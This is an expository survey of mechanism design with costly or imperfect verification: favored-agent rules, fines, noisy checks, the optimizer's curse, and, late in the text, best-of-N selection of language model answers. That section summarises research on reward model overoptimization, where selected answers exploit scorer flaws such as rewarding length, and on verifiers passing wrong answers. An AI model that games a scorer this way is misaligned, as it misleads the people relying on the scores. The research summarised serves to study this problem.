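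In the running example, a fine equal to the value of the good halves the effective cost to 0.04. Agent 2 needs to claim only 0.28 instead of 0.40 to challenge agent 1, and the principal checks half the claims it would otherwise have to check. The principal's payoff rises from 0.608 to 0.634.

The same calculation applies when agents find checks unpleasant or expensive, because any cost that a check imposes on a liar works like a fine. Ben-Porath and colleagues conclude that agents who could easily sit through an audit after lying are more likely to be favored, because deterring them takes more checks. The cost to an honest agent doesn't change the rule, as long as it is smaller than the value of the good. This is because the agents most tempted to lie win least often, and the principal never checks them when they are honest.

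The analysis depends heavily on the assumption that all agents value the good equally. If some agents wanted it more, they would accept a greater risk of a fine, or a longer audit, to get it. Fines and audits would then partly sort agents by how much they want the good, as prices do. Ben-Porath and colleagues leave that case open.

### Wasteful effort alongside checks

A principal might deliberately make agents waste effort. Many grant applications take weeks of work that gives the funder no information about the project. Economists call this *money burning*, and *Costly Verification and Money Burning* (Patel and Urgun, 2024) combines it with checks. In the model, an agent's benefit from the good is proportional to his value to the principal, so more valuable agents are willing to waste more effort to get it. The wasted effort also hurts the principal, because it takes agents away from useful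 work. Agents can quit at any time, which rules out enormous punishments.

The best rule takes one of two forms. In the first, the principal requires no wasted effort, pools the weaker agents, and relies on checks for the rest. In the second, the principal separates all values and always chooses the best agent. Under this second form, agents worth less than the cost of a check face only a requirement to waste effort, which increases with the value they claim. For agents worth more, the required effort stays constant and the probability of a check increases instead. Checks can't replace wasted effort completely, since a weak agent has little to lose if a check exposes him.

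Their example has two agents and a checking cost of 4. Each agent is worth 1 with 76 percent probability, and is otherwise equally likely to be worth any whole number from 2 to 7. With checks alone, the principal treats all agents worth 5 or less alike and checks winners worth more than 5 about half the time. With both checks and effort, it checks a winner worth 7 only about one time in eight. The principal's expected payoff works out to 1.84 with a lottery, 1.89 with checks alone, 2.18 with effort alone and 2.20 with both.

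So effort does nearly all the work in this example, but only because better agents want the good more.

### Agents with limited money

Payments have a similar weakness when some agents can't afford them. *Mechanism design with financially constrained agents and costly verification* (Li, 2021) studies a government that distributes something like subsidized apartments and wants them to go to the people who value them most. An open market would exclude poor households that value an apartment highly. The government can charge prices and hand out cash, but it has to cover its own costs. It can't check how much a household values an apartment, but it can check, at a cost, how much money the household has and penalize a false report.

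The best scheme has two stages. Households first report their budgets, receive cash, and decide whether to pay to enter a lottery for the apartments. The winners may then sell, but they owe a tax if they do. Households that report a low budget get more cash and a cheaper lottery ticket, but pay a higher tax if they sell, which discourages them from entering only to resell. The government randomly checks only households that report a low budget.

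The cost of checks determines the form of the help. Generous cash payments tempt every richer household to pose as poor, whereas a discount on an apartment tempts only those who value the apartment. When checks are cheap, the government should therefore help poor households mainly with cash. As checks become more expensive, it should rely more on discounts. If they are expensive enough, it should stop checking and offer rich and poor the same terms.

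## Checks that make mistakes

A funder that audits a researcher by reading ten of his hundred notebooks may happen to pick the ten good ones, or the ten worst. So a check can go wrong in two ways. In a *false pass*, an agent exaggerates and the check confirms his claim. In a *false failure*, an agent tells the truth and the check contradicts him. (Agents still know their own values here. Honest mistakes in the claims themselves are a separate problem.)

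The two errors do different kinds of damage. The table shows the principal's payoff in the running example when a check costs 0.08 and makes only one of the two errors, 10 percent of the time. The principal adjusts its rule to the error, and nobody gets the good if the chosen agent fails his check.

| Number of agents | Perfect checks | 10% of false claims pass | 10% of true claims fail |
|---|---|---|---|
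| 2 | 0.608 | 0.603 | 0.567 |
| 10 | 0.829 | 0.700 | 0.738 |
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.700 | 0.811 |

False failures waste the same share of checked awards regardless of the number of agents, but false passes give weak agents a reason to lie, and a large pool contains many of them.

### Nothing to lose

Under the favored-agent rule, agent 2 never wins by reporting honestly if his value is below 0.40. With perfect checks, he can't win by lying either, so he is indifferent between the two. If checks pass even one false claim in a thousand, he strictly prefers to claim a value of 1, because lying now gives him some chance of winning. Pereyra and Silva (2020), in *Optimal object assignment mechanisms with imperfect type verification*, make the same point about the rule that gives the best objects to the agents with the highest claims. The agent with the lowest value would claim the highest, since there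 is a "perhaps small but positive chance" that the claim would pass.

The favored agent also has a reason to lie. If agent 1's value is below 0.40, he wins 40 percent of the time by being honest. Suppose checks miss a quarter of all lies. If he claims 1, he still wins whenever agent 2 is below the threshold, and he also wins a quarter of the remaining contests, so his chance rises to 55 percent. The favored-agent rule makes only as many checks as it needs to keep agents honest when checks are accurate, so it has no margin for error.

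To repair the rule, let d be the probability that a check catches a lie. A liar who loses the whole good with probability d is as badly off as one who always loses the share d of it, so the condition for honesty is the one for costly checks with limited punishments:

p(t′) ≥ p(t) − d · q(t).

If the principal checks every winner and d is 0.75, the weakest agent must again win at least a quarter as often as the strongest.

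Li's results therefore carry over, including the limit on the principal's payoff. With d = 0.75 and a checking cost of 0.08, the principal earns 0.616 with three agents and no more with three hundred.

The principal can reduce false passes by checking the winner twice. If the errors are independent, two checks miss one lie in sixteen. With ten agents, this raises the payoff from 0.616 to 0.676, even though the principal now pays 0.16 for each winner it checks. If both checks rely on the same doctored records, the second catches no additional lies.

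Fines can also make up for unreliable checks. With d = 0.75, a fine worth a third of the good makes lying exactly as unattractive as it was under perfect checks. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, note that if the principal could punish without limit, unreliable checks would be essentially as good as perfect ones. But this requires honest agents to pass every check, because otherwise some of them will be fined.

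### When honest agents fail

The principal never had to carry out its threat to withhold the good when checks were perfect, but now it does so against honest agents when a check wrongly fails them.

It also has to decide what to do with the good after a failed check. In the running example, giving the good to the runner-up creates a new reason to lie. Suppose agent 2 is worth 0.1 but claims 0.41. If agent 1 claims more, the principal checks agent 1, and if agent 1 fails, agent 2 gets the good without a check. This happens about 6 percent of the time when a tenth of true claims fail the check, whereas an honest agent 2 worth 0.1 never wins.

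If the principal keeps the good instead, contests become less valuable, so it should hold fewer of them. Agent 2 then has to claim 0.54 rather than 0.40 before the principal checks anyone. With more agents, the principal does better by checking the runner-up too, which raises the payoff from 0.738 to 0.804 when there are ten agents. The principal can no longer plan all its checks from the claims alone, since the result of the first check determines whether it needs a second.

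### Slight noise, pure noise and facts nobody can check

Ben-Porath and colleagues show that if checks are nearly perfect, a rule close to the favored-agent rule does nearly as well as the best possible rule. If checks are pure noise, the principal does best by giving the good, without checking, to the agent with the highest expected value. They point out that this is also a favored-agent rule, with a threshold that nobody can reach. For checks of intermediate accuracy, they write only that "the range in between is more complex."

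How accurate the checks must be depends on the number of agents. If checks miss 1 percent of lies, the principal loses less than 0.001 with two agents and 0.073 with a hundred, compared with perfect checks. The loss with a hundred agents is the same as when a caught liar keeps 1 percent of his benefit.

Information that no check can reveal is easier to handle than unreliable checks. Ben-Porath and colleagues split what an agent knows into a part v that a check reveals and a part u that it does not. The principal gains nothing by asking about u, just as it gains nothing from claims it never checks. It therefore asks only about v, treats the agent's average value given v as his value, and uses the favored-agent rule as before.

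Suppose each agent's value is the average of his research record and his commitment to the project, both spread evenly between 0 and 1 and unrelated to each other. The principal can check the record for 0.08 but can't check commitment. The principal should give the good to agent 1 unless agent 2 claims a record above 0.57. This rule earns the principal 0.534, compared with 0.560 if the same check revealed both parts.

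### A choice between a harder and an easier test

Economists have made progress on the cases between these two ends by changing other parts of the problem. In *Optimal assignment mechanisms with imperfect verification*, Pereyra and Silva (2023) assume that verification is free. Every agent produces a signal, such as an exam score, and higher scores are relatively more likely to come from agents with higher values. The agents choose before they know their scores. There are so many agents that the principal can predict exactly how many will have each value and score. The principal hands out objects of high and low quality, such as places at better and worse universities, and wants to maximize the agents' average benefit.

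In their example, half the agents are strong and half are weak. A weak agent gains 1 from a low-quality object and 2 from a high-quality one, while a strong agent gains 2 and 4. There are enough high-quality objects for half the agents and enough low-quality ones for everybody. Scores run from 0 to 1. A strong agent scores below s with probability s², and a weak agent scores above s with probability (1 − s)².

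If the principal knew who was strong, the average benefit would be 2.5. Handing the high-quality objects to everyone who scores above 0.5 gives 2.375. The best rule gives 2.415 by letting each agent choose between two tracks:

- On track A, he gets a high-quality object if he scores at least 0.64, and a low-quality one otherwise.
- On track B, he needs only 0.36 for a high-quality object, but he gets nothing if he scores below 0.15.

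A strong agent who chooses track B gets nothing 2 percent of the time. A weak agent who chose it would get nothing 28 percent of the time, which is just enough to keep him on track A. As a result, 87 percent of strong agents and 13 percent of weak ones get high-quality objects, compared with 75 and 25 percent when the principal uses scores alone.

With more than two values, the best rule may need more tracks, but they follow the same pattern. Agents with higher values choose tracks with a lower bar for a high-quality object and a higher bar for getting anything. Pereyra and Silva prove this by showing that the principal should always give better rewards for higher scores. If an honest agent's overall chances stay the same, this makes his track less attractive to a weaker agent, who is less likely to score high.

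Hungary has a similar arrangement for university admissions, according to Pereyra and Silva. Students choose between a normal exam and a high-level exam, which is harder to pass but can earn them bonus points. Those who take the harder exam have a better chance of entering one of their preferred programs but also a greater risk of getting no place.

The threat of getting nothing has to be real, so when low-quality objects are plentiful, the best rule leaves some of them unused even though some agents get nothing. The rule also favors people who can tolerate risk. Pereyra and Silva cite suggestive evidence that poorer students are more risk averse, so tracks could widen inequality. They propose offering different tracks to students from different income groups.

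Their result is discouraging for a principal whose objects are all identical. The best rule then ignores what the agents say and gives the objects to those with the highest signals. Each track would have a single bar, and everyone would choose the track with the lowest bar, because the principal has no second prize that could make a strong agent's choice unattractive to a weak one.

Claims are still useful in the grant problem, where checks cost money and the funder can use claims to decide whose check is worth paying for. In Pereyra and Silva's model, the principal has already seen everyone's signal for free. Their results also require many agents. They prove that rules for a finite number of agents can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff as the numbers of agents and objects grow together, so we can conclude little from this about two applicants and one grant.

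### How well one agent can pass for another

Assuming that a check misses the same share of all lies simplifies the analysis but is often unrealistic. For example, a decent researcher can pass for a good one more easily than a hopeless one can. Ball and Kattwinkel model this with one agent and a set of free pass-fail tests. The agent makes a claim, the principal picks a test, and the agent's true type determines his chance of passing if he tries. He can always fail on purpose, as a good pianist can play badly, so if failing brings a reward, the principal can't treat failure as proof of weakness.

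Their central measure is the *authentication rate*, α(t|t′), the probability that an agent of type t′ passes the test meant for type t. However, the right test for a type may depend on what the principal wants to do. Suppose every type can pass as itself, and the only other imitations that work are type 1 as type 2, type 2 as type 3, and type 3 as type 1. To reward only types 1 and 2, the principal must use the test for type 2. To reward only types 2 and 3, it must use the test for type 3. So type 2 has to take different tests in the two cases.

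Ball and Kattwinkel work out when this can't happen. One test is *more discerning* than another for a given type if the principal can convert its results, perhaps with some randomness, so that the true type passes as often as on the other test and nobody else passes more often. The conversion must also never make failing better than passing. If each type has a test that is more discerning than all the others, the principal can use that test for every purpose. When honest agents always pass, a simple condition on the authentication rates is enough:

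α(t₃|t₂) · α(t₂|t₁) ≤ α(t₃|t₁).

An agent's chance of passing as t₃ directly must be at least as high as its chance of passing first as t₂ and then, independently, as t₃. This condition holds, for example, when every mismatch between claim and evidence has the same chance of going undetected, or when the chance of passing falls exponentially with the distance between claim and truth.

Their measure can be applied to the allocation of a single good. If honest agents always pass and the principal checks every winner, honesty requires

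p(t′) ≥ α(t|t′) · p(t).

The agent's true value now appears on the right, so a given lie is no longer worth the same to every agent. Small lies also matter because they are more likely to pass. In the running example with free checks, suppose an agent worth 0 passes as an agent worth 1 a quarter of the time, and the chance of passing falls exponentially with the size of the lie. An agent worth 0.9 then passes as one worth 1 about 87 percent of the time. The principal can earn at most 0.612, compared with 0.667 if every lie had the same 25 percent chance of passing. It can earn 0.612 with only two agents, so adding a third doesn't increase the maximum.

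Ball and Kattwinkel apply the measure to selling, where payments are possible. A seller can partly verify how much a buyer values a product, for example by checking whether he is a student. The buyer can walk away at any time, so the worst punishment is to refuse him the product. Without verification, the seller should charge everyone the same price. Verification lets the seller charge more to buyers who value the product more, because they might be refused if they claim a lower value.

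Suppose buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, production is free, and a buyer with valuation 1 can pass as one with valuation 0.5 about 37 percent of the time. The best prices then range from 0.36 to 0.64, and the seller earns 0.296 per buyer on average. The seller would earn 0.25 with a single price of 0.50, and 0.50 with perfect verification. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that as verification improves, the best rule changes smoothly from the single price to the rule that is best under perfect verification.

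Their method extends to auctions with several bidders, where the optimal rule favors bidders whose valuations the seller can verify more precisely. Under the favored-agent rule, by contrast, an agent improves his position by becoming more expensive to check. Keeping tidy records would therefore help an agent in the first model but hurt him in the second.

### Rewarding accuracy when nobody knows the noise

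To use authentication rates, the principal has to know how likely each lie is to pass. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, require the principal to know much less. In their leading example, students take an exam at home and report their own scores between 0 and 1. A teacher can make some of them retake it under supervision, and wants to give each student a grade close to his true competence with as few retakes as possible. Reporting honestly must be a best choice for each student whatever the others do, honest students must never receive less than they deserve, and there is a limit on how far below zero a grade can go.

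If retakes are perfectly accurate and grades can't be negative, the best rule resembles the favored agent's guarantee. The teacher picks a cutoff g and gives a grade of g, without a retake, to everyone who claims less than g. A student who claims a higher score t faces a retake with probability (t − g)/t and gets zero if he lied. A liar can expect exactly g, which he could have had by being honest. Meir and colleagues prove that for any rule that meets their requirements, some cutoff does at least as well on both accuracy and the number of retakes. With the distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, the teacher can keep the average overgrading below 5 percent while retesting 20 percent of students.

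This rule fails if retakes are noisy. A student with a true competence of 0.8 may score 0.7 on the retake and lose everything. Meir and colleagues therefore require only that honest students get at least their true competence on average. Their only assumption about the noise is that the retake score equals true competence on average.

Their solution uses a *scoring rule*, a formula that pays a forecaster the most, on average, when he reports his true expectation. The simplest version works as follows for a student who claims t:

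1. With probability t, the teacher calls him in for a retake. If he scores s, his grade is 2s − 0.75.
2. Otherwise, his grade is t + 0.25.

If his true competence is x, his expected grade is 0.25 + 2xt − t², which is highest when t = x. Exaggerating lowers his expected grade by the square of the exaggeration. For example, a student with a competence of 0.6 expects 0.61 if he is honest, 0.60 if he claims 0.7, and 0.52 if he claims 0.9. No single retake has to prove that he lied. He also has no reason to fail on purpose, because a higher retake score always raises his grade.

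The drawbacks are inaccuracy and a lot of checking. If competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the teacher retests half the students and overgrades them by 0.083 on average. Grades can also fall to −0.75. More elaborate versions bring the bias as close to zero as desired, but need more retakes or harsher penalties. Meir and colleagues don't prove that these rules are the best possible. They conjecture that if negative grades are forbidden, no rule beats a random choice between retesting everyone and giving everyone full marks.

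Meir and colleagues also describe a way to avoid retakes when a teacher knows exactly how many students there are at each level of competence but not who they are. The teacher finds the highest score that too many students have claimed and retests everyone who claimed it. In the only equilibrium, all students are honest, so nobody has to retake the test. The researchers call this a "toy mechanism" because a teacher is unlikely to know the exact numbers.

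Under all of these rules, one student's high grade takes nothing away from another, whereas a principal with a single grant has to turn someone down. To adapt the simple scoring rule to the running example, the principal picks one of the two agents at random and asks for his claim t. With probability t, it checks him and gives him the good with a probability equal to his measured value. If it doesn't check him, it gives him the good with probability (1 + t)/2. If he doesn't get the good, the other agent does. Honesty is then his best choice under any noise that averages to zero, but after paying for checks the principal earns only 0.502, compared with 0.500 from tossing a coin. Better adaptations may exist.

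## Why the best-looking claim is usually overestimated

An agent can be honest and still be wrong about his own value. A researcher who has run a small pilot study knows what the pilot found, but the full project may turn out better or worse. Suppose every applicant reports his estimate honestly and the errors average out to zero. If a funder picks the project with the highest estimate, it will still turn out worse than estimated on average, because the highest estimate is usually high partly by chance.

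Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They had in mind a company that compares several investments and picks the one with the highest estimated return, but the curse affects anyone who picks the best of several uncertain estimates.

### How choosing creates the error

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner is the candidate with the highest estimate, and the best candidate is the one with the highest true value. The two may differ.

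1. The winner's true value can't exceed the best candidate's. So the winner's estimate exceeds his own true value by at least as much as it exceeds the best candidate's true value.
2. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best candidate's estimate.
3. Together, these two facts mean that the error in the winner's estimate is at least as large as the error in the best candidate's estimate.
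4. Luck has no influence on who is truly best, so the error in the best candidate's estimate averages zero. The error in the winner's estimate therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if luck ever changes who wins.

For example, suppose the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent error from the same distribution.

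| Number of candidates | Winner's estimate, on average | Winner's true value, on average | Best candidate's true value, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

With ten candidates, the principal expects 2.18 and gets 1.09. With a hundred, it gets more, but the shortfall also grows, from 1.09 to 1.77. The shortfall grows more slowly as more candidates are added. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a study of how to select among a language model's answers, uses the standard result that the highest of N standard normal draws averages at most √(2 log N).

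Smith and Winkler begin with a more extreme case, in which all candidates have the same true value and only the errors differ. The highest of three estimates is then too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. Differences in true value reduce the overestimate because luck is less likely to decide the winner, but by less than they first reported. A later correction (Smith and Winkler 2007) fixed an error in their simulation. For three candidates whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the corrected average disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, even though the principal picks the right candidate 73 percent of the time.

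Shared errors also reduce this overestimation. Suppose two projects are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the winner's estimate is too high by 0.5 on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, as they might when both projects depend on the same forecast, the winner's average error is zero. The principal may still be badly wrong about both projects, but choosing the higher estimate doesn't add to the error on average.

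### Exaggeration and the auction version

In earlier sections, agents exaggerated their claims, and the principal could stop them with checks and penalties. The optimizer's curse occurs even when every agent reports exactly what he believes, so a penalty for lying can't reduce it.

The *winner's curse* in auctions is a closer parallel. In 1971, the petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell claimed that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases. According to *Common Value Auctions and the Winner’s Curse*, they blamed bidders for relying on their own estimates of a lease and ignoring what winning implied. A company tends to win when its estimate is higher than everyone else's, which suggests that the estimate is too high. In an experiment reported in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, the problem grew with the number of bidders and with their uncertainty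 about the prize.

In that kind of auction, many people estimate the value of one thing, and the one who overestimates it most pays too much. In the optimizer's curse, one principal compares estimates of different things and may pay nothing for any of them. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman notes that the mathematics is similar. He also stresses that the optimizer may be choosing well, even while overestimating how good the choice will be.

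Overestimating the winner can lead the principal to give the good away when keeping it would be better. Suppose the principal could keep the good for a use worth 1.5. With ten candidates, a winning estimate of 2.18 seems to justify giving the good away, but the winner is worth only 1.09 on average.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as one piece of evidence and combine it with what the principal knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule. When true values and errors both follow normal distributions, this means moving each estimate part of the way back to the average:

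corrected estimate = average + b · (estimate − average)

b = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so both variances in the example are 1. That makes b one half and reduces an estimate of 2.18 to 1.09, which is the value the principal gets on average.

The correction can change the ranking of candidates only if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose applicant A's estimate of 2.0 comes from a tiny pilot and has an error with a standard deviation of 2, while applicant B's estimate of 1.5 comes from a large pilot and has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then b is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so the corrected estimates are 0.4 and 1.2, and the principal should choose B.

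Over many such pairs of applicants, choosing the higher raw estimate gives an average true value of 0.32, and choosing the higher corrected estimate gives 0.40. A principal who could see the true values would get 0.56, the maximum. So the correction recovers about a third of what the principal loses by relying on raw estimates.

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction to the subject, describes a choice among ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine have noisy labels, the highest of which is 60. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of those nine boxes and made the labels by adding the difference between two random numbers to the true count, so the box marked 50 was the right choice.

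But the person choosing doesn't know that all nine boxes hold 45 coins. If he knows only that such boxes hold 45 on average, the right choice depends on how much their contents vary. By the formula above, he should take the box marked 60 if the standard deviation of the contents is more than about 6 coins, and the box marked 50 otherwise.

So the correction requires knowledge about the candidates as a group, which the principal may not have. Several other commenters raise this objection, and Ben-Haim asks where the required probabilities would come from. One of his alternatives is to set a minimum acceptable value and choose the candidate whose estimate is the most standard deviations of error above it. With a minimum of 0.5, B is the safer choice, since his estimate is two standard deviations above the minimum and A's is only three quarters of one. This method needs no information about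 the group, but its answer depends on the minimum, and it favors A when the minimum is above 1.33.

Organizations that run many experiments can estimate the variances from past results. At Meta, teams test product changes on random groups of users and launch the ones that look best, so the measured effects of the launched changes tend to be too high. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that adjusts each result according to the characteristics of its own experiment. The researchers, who work at Meta, report that it reduced the bias more than existing methods did, in simulations and on the company's own data.

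*SAGE* (2026) applies the same formula to a system that repeatedly rewrites a language model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. The measured gains multiply to a 29.4 percent improvement, which the paper calls optimistically biased. Measurement noise was larger than the true differences between versions, so the formula moves a typical result more than halfway to the average.

Many researchers skip this step. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) sampled 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the past decade of *Management Science*, the journal that published Smith and Winkler's article. All but two evaluated their proposed policies with a method that produces over-optimistic results for this reason.

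The best correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes between finding the best option and estimating the chosen option's value. A principal that must give the good to somebody only needs to find the best candidate. If it can keep the good, or has to decide whether a check is worth its cost, it also needs an accurate estimate of that candidate's value.

### Why the allocation model avoids the problem

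Under the favored-agent rule, the principal often picks the highest claim but is never disappointed on average. When an agent is uncertain, his value t is his best estimate given everything he knows, so it already corrects for overestimation. Agents who report 0.9 are therefore worth 0.9 on average, whether or not they win.

An estimate can be right on average in two ways. In the normal example, candidates whose true value is 1 have raw estimates that average 1, but candidates whose raw estimate is 1 have true values that average only 0.5. The principal sees only the estimate, so it needs the second average. An agent in the model already makes this adjustment, so if his pilot gives a raw estimate of 2.18, he claims 1.09.

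This protection holds only if the agent knows how reliable his evidence is and what agents like him are usually worth, and if the other agents' claims contain no further information about him. The second condition holds in the model because values are assumed to be independent. If the same optimistic forecast affected all ten applicants, the principal could still learn something by comparing their estimates, even if each applicant had corrected his own properly.

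When agents report raw estimates, the principal overestimates what it gains from choosing among them. Suppose there are two agents, a check costs 0.5, and the check confirms only that an agent reported his estimate honestly. The principal treats the estimates as values and expects the higher one to average 0.80, so it expects to earn 0.30 by always choosing and checking the agent who reports it. That agent is worth only 0.40 on average, so the principal loses 0.10. Choosing by coin flip without checks would have earned 0.

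Penalties after the award can go wrong in a worse way, by punishing honest agents. In the normal example, an honest winner turns out to be worth less than his raw estimate 10 times out of 11 with ten agents, and 100 times out of 101 with a hundred. A principal that treats every shortfall as a lie would therefore punish nearly all its winners, though none of them lied. Even if agents corrected their estimates, half of the winners would fall short. To punish only liars, the principal must compare each claim with the evidence the agent had when he made it.

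The principal can also make the correction itself, if it knows how reliable each agent's evidence is. But an agent may want to hide how reliable its evidence is. Applicant A above would win if he could pass off his tiny pilot as a large one, so the principal must be able to check the size of the pilot as well as its result.

### Which claims to check

A *belief check* reveals what the agent knew when he made his claim. For example, the funder reads the pilot data and confirms that the applicant reported them correctly. A *truth check* reveals what the agent is actually worth, for instance through a full trial of the project. The distinction doesn't matter in the favored-agent model, because the principal cares only about averages and the agent's belief is right on average.

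A belief check can stop agents from lying, but it doesn't remove the optimizer's curse. Even if all ten agents are honest and the principal reads all their records, the winner will still be worth 1.09 on average. The principal should correct the claims first and then check the agent with the highest corrected claim, net of the checking cost. If it checks the agent with the highest raw claim instead, it may incur that cost to confirm the records of an agent it shouldn't choose.

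Truth checks give the principal new information even when everyone is honest, so it may be worth making several. Suppose the four highest raw claims are 2.18, 1.42, 0.93 and 0.53, which are the averages for ten agents in the normal example. The corrected claims are 1.09, 0.71, 0.46 and 0.27, and each agent's true value still varies around his corrected claim with a standard deviation of 0.71. The principal decides in advance how many of the top claims to check, and after the checks it picks the agent who looks best, even if it hasn't checked that agent.

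| Truth checks, starting from the top | Expected true value of the chosen agent | Gain from the last check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | – |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.07 |

If a truth check costs 0.10, the principal should therefore check the top two claims and stop. At 0.15 it should check none. It could do somewhat better by checking claims one at a time and stopping after a very good result. If the agents are honest, checking one at a time is Doval's search problem, in which the searcher can take a box without opening it.

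If the principal can check only one agent here, checking the runner-up is as useful as checking the leader. Checking the leader helps if he turns out to be worse than the runner-up's corrected claim, and checking the runner-up helps if he turns out to be better than the leader's corrected claim. The expected gain is the same in both cases because the two agents are equally uncertain.

When two applicants' estimates differ in uncertainty, the principal should check the less certain one. Consider again applicants A and B, whose corrected estimates are 0.4 and 1.2. A truth check on A is worth 0.09, because a project with so little evidence behind it could still turn out to be excellent. A truth check on B is worth less than 0.01, because even if B's project proved disappointing, it would probably still look better than A's. The principal should therefore give B the grant if there is no check,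 but should check A if there is one. A also made the highest raw claim, but it is the right one to check only because it is so uncertain.

These calculations assume that agents report honestly whether or not they face a check. If they would otherwise lie, the principal also has to use its checks to deter lies. The next section covers how to do this when the number of checks is fixed. Checks that can be wrong, as in the previous section, are worth less than the table shows.

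### Picking the best of many answers from a language model

Language model developers often use *best-of-N sampling*. The model writes N answers to the same question, a second program scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The scorer is usually a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer or which are correct. An answer gains nothing from being chosen, so if the chosen answer is worse than its score suggested, the only causes are selection and the scorer's errors.

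Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurement. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and called its scores the "gold" scores. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it, mostly on 90,000 comparisons, and used these to select answers written by models from the GPT-3 family. As N grew, the gold score of the selected answer rose at first and later fell. It followed the curve

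gold score = d · (α − β · d), where d² = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The quantity d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the scorer. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then tested it with values up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to results already seen.

The optimizer's curse in its simplest form can't explain the fall. In the normal example, a higher estimate always means a higher true value on average, though the difference in true value is smaller than the estimates suggest. More candidates therefore increase the disappointment but still improve the choice. Gao and colleagues point this out and suspect that the scorers become unreliable on unusual answers, which a large N turns up. For example, a scorer that has learned to rate longer answers higher may keep doing so long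 after extra length has stopped helping.

For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, have a more specific explanation. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Correct answers may score better on average, but if the scores of wrong answers vary more, the very highest scores will eventually belong to wrong answers. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, this happens at roughly

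N = exp( (difference in average scores)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and the correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives about 23 answers if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.4, and about 270,000 if it is 1.2. A small change in the scorer can therefore determine whether the problem shows up in practice.

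Yano and colleagues tested this on an existing collection of answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. The answers came from fairly small older models such as Llama-3-8B, and six open reward models scored them. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew.

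They also propose a rule for when to stop. It uses the scores so far to guess which answers are correct and estimate the turning point, then stops once N has passed it, though never before 32 answers. On the reward model with the most frequent declines, the rule improved accuracy and saved computation in the cases where accuracy would have fallen, but brought no improvement where accuracy kept rising. The rule treats the higher-scoring group of answers as correct, so it can fail when wrong answers score higher on average.

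Picking the best of N answers can make the reported confidence less accurate, even if the scorer makes no mistakes. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) shows this mathematically, not experimentally, for systems that may act only if they report at least a minimum level of confidence. The result holds if the true chance of success is below that minimum and the scorer never gives a less confident report a higher score.

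Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, show that when a scorer only passes or fails each answer, a pass is weaker evidence that the answer is good if it took many attempts to get one. Suppose the scorer passes all good answers and 5 percent of bad ones. If half the model's answers are good, about 5 percent of the passes are false, but if only 5 percent are good, about 49 percent are.

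To test this, they had the language model Qwen3-8B write up to eight answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. A program passed the answers whose final result matched the official one. Three mathematicians with doctorates examined 100 passed answers from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group an answer came from. The mathematicians also rejected answers that reached the correct result through faulty reasoning. Two language models judged 1,000 passed answers from each group.

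| Attempts before the program had both passed and failed an answer | False passes found by mathematicians | Found by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Found by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28 and 35 percent could be chance, but the difference between 28 and 49 percent is too large to be chance. The problems that took more attempts were also harder, so the experiment doesn't show that extra attempts make any particular answer worse. This matters little to a principal deciding how far to trust a pass, because a long run of failures is a sign that the problem is hard for the model. The language models reported only about a quarter to a half as many false passes as the mathematicians, so a principal that relied on them would have seen the trend but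 badly underestimated how common false passes were.

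## Several units and a limited number of checks

So far the principal has had one good to give and no limit on checks except their cost. Real funders often have several grants and a fixed staff of reviewers, and a budget or a quota may rule out some combinations of winners. Each of these features changes the best rule differently.

### Several identical units

In *Optimal multi-unit allocation with costly verification*, Chua, Hu and Liu (2023) study a principal who has n identical units to allocate among more than n agents. Each agent can use at most one unit, and the cost of a check may differ between agents. Everything else is as in the favored-agent model.

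The number t* − c again decides who is favored. Call it an agent's *floor*. With n units, the principal favors the n agents with the highest floors, and proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the favored agent whose floor is lowest. If no unfavored agent claims a net value above that floor, this favored agent gets a unit unchecked.
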